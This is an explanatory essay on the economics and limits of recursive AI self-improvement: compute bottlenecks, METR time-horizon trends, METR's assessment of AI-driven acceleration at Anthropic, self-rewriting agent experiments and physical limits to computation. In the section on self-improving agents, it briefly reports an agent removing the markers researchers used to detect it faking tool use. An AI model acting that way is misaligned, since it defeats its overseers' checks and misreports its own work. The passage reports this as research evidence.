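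The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the companies did not publish how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the estimate for large experiments badly wrong. The estimate for raw compute is also fragile. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

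Even if they are complements, the limit might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a version of the formula in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Progress could not accelerate without limit, but thirty years of progress at the current pace would take a year, at least until the rising difficulty slowed it.

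Compute per researcher has also changed by orders of magnitude without stopping progress, which would be surprising if research needed compute and researchers in a fixed proportion. This is weaker evidence about large experiments, because the number of them may not have risen with compute.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI researchers might work around a shortage of compute. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could experiment on models of that quality. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same algorithms also improve the largest models. If experiments are only useful on models that keep pace with the largest ones, the number of useful experiments researchers can run stays the same.

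Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant ability to do this doesn't remove the bottleneck. It multiplies the number of useful experiments by a fixed amount, and growth must still stop accelerating. To avoid this, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. This may not be easy. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

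AI researchers could save some compute by removing errors before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for an existing model. It is unclear how long these savings would last. Eth and Davidson themselves suggest that research might get harder more quickly if compute stayed fixed. In the past, each larger generation of computers made new kinds of algorithm worth trying, and researchers could find the easy improvements at that scale first.

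Training time is a separate bottleneck, since Ord's generation time can't be shorter than a training run. Eth and Davidson expect it to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because developers could use part of each gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could train for a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute.

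### Tadepalli's two conditions

Compute for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour, the compute for running AI researchers and the compute for training new models. Human labour matters as long as there are research tasks that AI can't do. The simple model leaves it out because it assumes AI can already do them all.

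Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops that assumption. He objects that models which only count researchers treat quantity as a substitute for quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In his model, research consists of many different tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do some. Better technology helps in two ways:

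- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, not capability.

The number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The tasks are complements, so a lot of work on one can't fully make up for a lack of work on another.

Suppose that efficiency rises but capability does not. AI labour becomes abundant on the tasks that AI can do, and people move to the rest, which then limit the whole. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity reaches at most

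human capacity ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now describes how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research capacity only about sixfold. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

Suppose AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. It can do more and more tasks, but the same computers have to do them all. Total research capacity can then never exceed that of the human researchers plus a fixed number of AI researchers. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows.

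Growth with fixed compute therefore keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve quickly enough. Tadepalli gives each its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Both must be above 1, and the smaller one determines the long-run growth rate.

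Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. He estimates efficiency returns by dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second, which gives 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four very different estimates. The most heavily weighted is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Alone, it would give efficiency returns of about 1.4. The lowest comes from a study that retrained older types of model with and without particular improvements. That study attributed most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grew with compute. Tadepalli uses only the remainder, which alone would give returns of about 0.1. If the study is right, past efficiency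 gains may be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with fixed compute.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes AI can do every research task up to that length and none longer. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software rather than more compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

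That result is less secure than it looks, because the 60% depends on only 15 test tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same formula to all tasks longer than one hour, far less of the remaining work becomes automatic with each doubling, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations in which he varied six inputs within plausible ranges.

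| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that led to an intelligence explosion when he drew the inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Choosing different ranges would change the share.

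His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all five other inputs together.

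The model's most important omission is compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting it as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower his central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.8. The lower figure does not include any further reduction from compute no longer growing.

Other omissions make the model too cautious. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, although some experts expect AI research to be almost fully automated within a few years. Full automation would remove the capability condition but not the efficiency one. If AI became much better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task.

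Steady exponential growth requires returns of exactly 1 in all of these models, but Eth and Davidson suggest that human intervention could produce it. Governments and companies might slow AI research whenever it seemed too fast and relax the limits when it seemed too slow, much as countries tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate of efficiency returns, a cap that lowered them by about 6% would prevent an explosion in his model. At the top of his range, 2.52, the cap would have to lower them by 60%, and at the bottom, 0.45, no cap would be needed.

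## What AI progress up to late 2026 shows about the curve

If AI already speeds up its own development, AI should be improving faster than growth in money, staff and chips can explain. To check this, researchers need a measure that works for both weak and strong models. They mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Tasks of a minute, an hour and a week

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They worked out the length of task that each model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

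| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR published the first two figures in January 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest. Taken at face value, the shrinking doubling times mean that growth has been faster than exponential. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the fast pace to reinforcement learning, for which companies had begun to use much more compute. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

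By early March 2026, the best AI models could do nearly all of METR's test tasks, which made their abilities harder to measure. In January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that by the end of the year the best model would handle tasks that take people 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. METR had also often estimated, rather than measured, how long people took on the longest tasks.

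METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Faisal, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

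Multiplying the time horizon by ten can be a small or a large step in difficulty, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so horizon growth in those years probably overstates progress. That would make any later speed-up look smaller than it was.

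Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

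Companies' own records suggest a large gap between tests and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts are 33 and 41 times too high, though some of the gap may arise because Naam inferred the forecast lengths from other test scores. More important for the curve, task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast, although four months is a short period.

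### Many benchmarks in one score

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models fail almost all of it and strong ones solve almost all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, links many benchmarks whose useful ranges overlap. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, much as Elo ratings compare players who have never met. Like Elo, the index has an arbitrary zero, so steady growth on it could be exponential on another scale, but a sudden change in slope is more meaningful.

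The slope for the best models roughly doubled in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds no comparable change on another test, WeirdML V2, but has little data on that test from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress on abilities that are harder to check automatically may not have sped up in the same way.

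### Exponential growth without feedback

Fast growth on either measure is not evidence that intelligence speeds up its own growth. Suppose people do all the research, companies triple their spending every year, and the time horizon grows with the square of spending. The horizon then grows ninefold a year without any feedback, and it stops growing when spending does.

The real inputs have grown about that fast. Tadepalli puts staff growth at leading AI companies at about 2.4-fold a year. Revenue, which pays for staff and chips, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

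Todd explains that this need not mean any company's growth rate was rising. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. A chart of the world's best AI models can likewise bend upwards when a company that is improving its models faster takes the lead.

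Growth in new computing capacity slowed while measured ability sped up. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. This makes chips a less likely cause of the speed-up but doesn't rule them out, because a company can buy a larger share of the chips sold or use more of its own for research.

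In December, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. By a common outside estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations several years earlier. If Kaplan is right, ever larger training runs explain little of the recent progress. But better algorithms don't by themselves show that AI is speeding up its own improvement, because people can find them by running more experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

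### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Separating the effects of feedback from those of growing inputs requires data that companies rarely share, but Anthropic gave METR some in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

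*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that released and unreleased models could go on the same timeline.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. For its overall judgement, METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

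| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this figure because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how difficult the tasks are, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

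Most but not all of the team shared the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of this evidence. METR says that even people who saw all of it could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

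METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they try far more now that they have AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

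Even on METR's figures, AI's contribution to the speed-up would account for less than half of Anthropic's current progress. If the contributions simply add up, a pace of 1.9 times the old one is the old pace plus 0.9. AI would account for 80% of that 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38% of current progress. At a pace of 1.4, its share would be 23%.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weak evidence that bottlenecks won't appear, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

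### A jump, a steeper line or a rising slope

The public scores also fit several other patterns of progress. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a stronger class of model. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models count against that, because they continue the steeper trend. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

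The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more serious alternative in a comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). He points out that OpenAI's slope on the ECI had already doubled in 2024, after the company introduced reasoning models and when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, but later. This would also help explain why the speed-up shrinks to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had sped up before October 2025.

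METR's 80% figure contradicts this explanation, but METR's reasons for it are redacted. One year of data is too little to distinguish a steeper line from a curve that keeps getting steeper, but more data could help. Anthropic's slope should stay at its new level if the company gained once from a better training method, and should rise again if AI is speeding up the research and does so more as it improves.

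### Cotra's extrapolation

The possibility that the slope keeps rising led to a dramatic forecast in 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

In this argument, progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four, and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as compute, their contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold for the total to double. Cotra uses a two- to threefold increase to allow for uncertainty.

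Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and this compute matter equally, and the compute grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is therefore four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work every day.

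In informal polls, where employees voted by adding emoji to messages, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Someone who works 12 times faster on a task may also still have to wait for a training run.

Cotra then expects the effect to compound, because better models help researchers build even better ones sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

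The same arithmetic gives a reason for caution, because a second doubling of the pace takes much more labour than the first. In the example with equal contributions, reaching eight units a year requires seven units from algorithms and 49 times the original labour, compared with nine times for the first doubling. That is more than a fivefold increase, even before discoveries get harder. If compute makes up two-thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending, the increase is almost thirteenfold. The loop compounds only if each improvement in the models raises research labour by enough to meet these growing requirements.

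If the starting speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, labour in the example rises 3.2-fold rather than ninefold, and far less feedback would already need to be at work.

Some recent forecasts have instead been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who helped with Cotra's modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of progress, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but said in a securities filing that it based this on expected future models rather than observations of current ones.

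### Programs that rewrite their own code

In small experiments, researchers can watch the loop round by round. They usually work with an agent, an AI model plus the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The agent edits this software, the researchers test the new version, and the process repeats.

An early example, from Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, was a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, including itself. It got better over several rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The same loop can therefore improve or degrade the program, depending on the model's ability.

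In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran a longer experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It started with a simple programming agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, let it rewrite its own code, and tested the result. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent's changes to itself included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions.

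The gains carried over to other language models and programming languages, so the agent had not simply adapted to one test. When the original agent did all the rewriting, the gains tapered off sooner, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. But the test measured programming, and the agents improved themselves by programming, which made that result more likely. The underlying model never changed, so all the gains came from using it better. A rise from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds is compound growth of a little over 1% per round, which is far from an explosion.

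An agent that performs better isn't reliably better at improving itself. Later in 2025, while building a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent's test score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become. This is direct but small-scale evidence against assuming that the ability to improve rises in step with other abilities.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. A fixed method can keep producing better agents even if the method never improves. Gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next, and changes from different rounds can interfere with each other. Unreliable feedback can also misdirect the process. In one of Zhang's experiments, the researchers wanted to stop an agent from faking tool use, but the agent removed the markers they used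 to detect the faking.

Few published experiments include the expensive step of training the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which used Gemini models to write and test programs, came close in 2025. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% because the calculation was a small part of the work.

### How far the record reaches

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-3.5's time horizon at about 30 seconds. Later models can finish a 40-hour week of work, so the horizon has doubled about twelve times. The population data behind the 1960 doomsday forecast covered only about five doublings. The AI record is therefore good evidence of exponential or faster growth over those twelve doublings, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

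At the latest pace, another eleven doublings would take a little over three years and bring the horizon to about 80,000 hours, roughly a whole career. METR could not time anyone on a task that long, and a task that no person could complete has no human time to measure. The time horizon therefore stops being measurable at about the point where growth far beyond the human level would begin. The ECI could continue for longer, but only if people keep finding benchmarks that the best models still fail and whose answers people can check.

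Before then, repeated measurements could show how strong the feedback is. If progress sped up again in 2027 while staff and compute grew no faster than before, a late benefit from reinforcement learning would be a much less likely explanation. Companies would have to publish their staff and compute figures along with their scores, but Anthropic removed much of that kind of evidence from METR's assessment. Even after a clear result, the feedback could weaken, for example if the next improvements required experiments too large for the available compute.

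## Physical, computational and informational limits on intelligence

Even if the feedback in AI research stayed strong, physics would still limit how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Some problems provably have no general solution, and no mind can work out facts for which it has no evidence. Intelligence therefore cannot grow exponentially forever, but the physical limits are very far above what today's machines can do.

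### Heat, energy and the speed of light

Computers give off heat partly because they erase information. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A machine that used 20 watts, like a human brain, and ran at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

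This minimum applies only to steps that lose information, such as erasing, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Swapping 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 loses nothing, because a second swap restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps. In practice computers make errors, and correcting them requires erasing, so some heat is unavoidable.

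Energy also limits speed. Lloyd derives the maximum from quantum mechanics:

operations per second = 2E ÷ (πħ)

A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule seconds. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because each one then runs more slowly.

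Nobody expects to build this computer, which would have to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. For ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atom, he estimates about 10^40 operations a second.

A leading AI chip does 10^15 to 10^16 calculations a second, each made up of perhaps a few thousand simple logical operations. That puts it about 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and about 30 below his absolute limit. Ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, so growing by 30 orders of magnitude takes only about 100 doublings.

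| Doubling time | Time to gain 20 orders of magnitude | Time to gain 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 133 years | 199 years |
| 1 year | 66 years | 100 years |
| 1 month | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |

Exponential growth in computing power per kilogram of matter would therefore have to end within about two centuries at the historical pace of Moore's law, and much sooner if AI sped it up. Before then, computing power per kilogram could still grow to a hundred billion billion times today's level.

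Thorstad expects physical constraints to slow growth much earlier. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power flows through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are limits of present technology. Lloyd's figures show that atoms could do far more than transistors, but they don't show whether anyone can build a replacement for transistors or how long that would take.

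The speed of light matters most for large or very fast computers. In the time a signal takes to cross Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit in the computer can flip about ten billion times, so most of the work has to happen in small regions that rarely communicate. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a galaxy-sized computer would have to work more like a civilisation of separate minds than like one mind.

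Using more matter would help for a while. A civilisation that expanded in all directions at a constant speed would fill a sphere, whose volume grows as the cube of time. Between its thousandth and two-thousandth years, its resources would grow eightfold, while a quantity that doubled every century would grow a thousandfold. Each doubling of resources would take longer than the last. After the first thousand years, the next doubling would take 260 years, and after the first ten thousand, it would take 2,600. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the number of stars in our galaxy at 200 billion, which is only about 38 doublings from one star.

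Cubic growth is a best case, because stars are not spread evenly and the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

Physics also rules out unlimited growth in intelligence itself, however we measure it. A fixed amount of matter and energy in a fixed space has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so it can form only finitely many different machines. On any measure, at least one of those machines has the highest score.

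### What undecidability and intractability leave open

No computer could solve every problem, even with unlimited time. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, discusses Rice's theorem, a related result which implies that no program can test every other program for a property such as being very intelligent. This looks like a serious obstacle for a machine that has to judge its own successors.

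But these theorems rule out only methods that work in every case. Mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that a certain program never finishes. No method can decide whether every program finishes, yet Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November. Similarly, a designer has to evaluate only the programs it might build. Yampolskiy accepts that Rice's theorem need not apply to programs written for a specific purpose. He thinks more practical difficulties remain, such as deciding whether a version that is better at chess but worse at poker is an improvement, or testing a mind more intelligent than the tester. The second difficulty is small for some abilities, such as proving theorems, because a simple program can check a proof it could never have found.

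A computer could eventually solve other problems, but the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes through 20 cities and about 7 × 10^79 through 60, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer 10^30 times as fast can handle only 100 more items in the same time.

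Most computer scientists believe that for a large family of problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points, every method needs rapidly growing amounts of computation as the hardest cases get larger. Yampolskiy infers that better solutions to these problems will have to come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. Progress on the travelling salesman problem is evidence against this. In 1954 researchers found the shortest route through 49 American cities, and in 2006 another team did it for 85,900 points on a computer chip. Checking every route would have been hopeless in both cases. The researchers succeeded because they found ways to rule out huge numbers of routes at once, and because real sets of points are rarely the hardest ones. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, since one that is 1% longer is nearly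 as good.

Approximation is useless for some tasks, such as breaking a code, because a key that is almost right does not decrypt the message. Lloyd's kilogram computer would need hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe to try every 256-bit key. Even a far more intelligent attacker would have no advantage unless the code has a weakness.

### Games with a best strategy

A ceiling on performance matters more in practice in some games than in others. Hutter compares tic-tac-toe, where anyone can learn perfect play, with chess, where perfect play exists but is out of practical reach.

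| Game | Possible positions | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Easy to learn |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10^20 | Known since 2007 (the game is a draw) |
| Chess | about 5 × 10^44 | Exists, but nobody knows it |
| Go | about 2 × 10^170 | Exists, but nobody knows it |

Hutter suspects that the universe contains enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player. A rough calculation supports him. Recording whether a chess position is a win, a loss or a draw takes two bits per position. At one bit per atom, the full table would weigh about 10^20 kilograms, a little over a thousandth of the Moon's mass. A table for Go would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains. But shortcuts can make perfect play easier to achieve. The team that solved checkers examined only about 10^14 of the game's positions.

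A perfect player still loses if it starts from a hopeless position. Hutter says two perfect players can differ only in speed and in the information they have. The best chess programs are rated several hundred Elo points above the world champion, so centuries of practice had left people well below perfect play. Outside games, there may be no best strategy, because new problems may keep appearing.

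### Experiments and the weather

Even a perfect reasoner needs evidence to learn which explanation is true. Suppose a disease has a million equally likely explanations, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. A scientist who tests the explanations one by one needs about half a million experiments on average, while a perfect scientist, who rules out half the remaining explanations each time, needs about 20. But no amount of intelligence can reliably find the answer with ten experiments, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities.

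Forecasting has a similar limit because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists measured today's weather a thousand times more accurately, the error would need about ten more doublings to reach its old size, so forecasts would stay useful for about 20 more days. A millionfold improvement would add about 40 days, so exponential progress in measurement would extend forecasts only linearly.

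Better measurements may help less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose the first halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day, and so on. Then even almost perfect measurements would extend it by no more than four days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It is the reverse of Solomonoff's speed explosion, because infinitely many improvements add up to only a finite gain.

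For decades meteorologists put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. They challenged it by adjusting the recorded weather at 732 moments in 2020 to make forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, match what happened next. The adjustments cut a standard measure of error after ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts stayed measurably better than ordinary ones for 33 days.

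Vonich and Hakim could make these adjustments only because they already knew the later weather, so the method cannot yet produce real forecasts. The adjusted starting states cut a second AI model's error by at most 21%, much less than they cut GraphCast's, which suggests that the adjustments partly compensated for faults in GraphCast.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. The version of one model, Pangu-Weather, that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances an hour at a time, errors grew more like those in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only two days. If GraphCast also lacks the butterfly effect, its month-long match with real weather is poor evidence that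 the atmosphere itself is predictable for that long.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past records would require about 10^30 years of data, roughly the time it would take for two nearly identical weather maps to occur. The estimate was sound for methods that search the records for a matching map, but it was not a limit on forecasting in general. AI models now make excellent forecasts after training on about 40 years of records because they learn general patterns.

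Improvements reported in 2026 show that hurricane forecasting had not yet reached its limit, whatever that is. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its model's three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that normally takes about a decade. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by September the model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

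### A program that never looks outside

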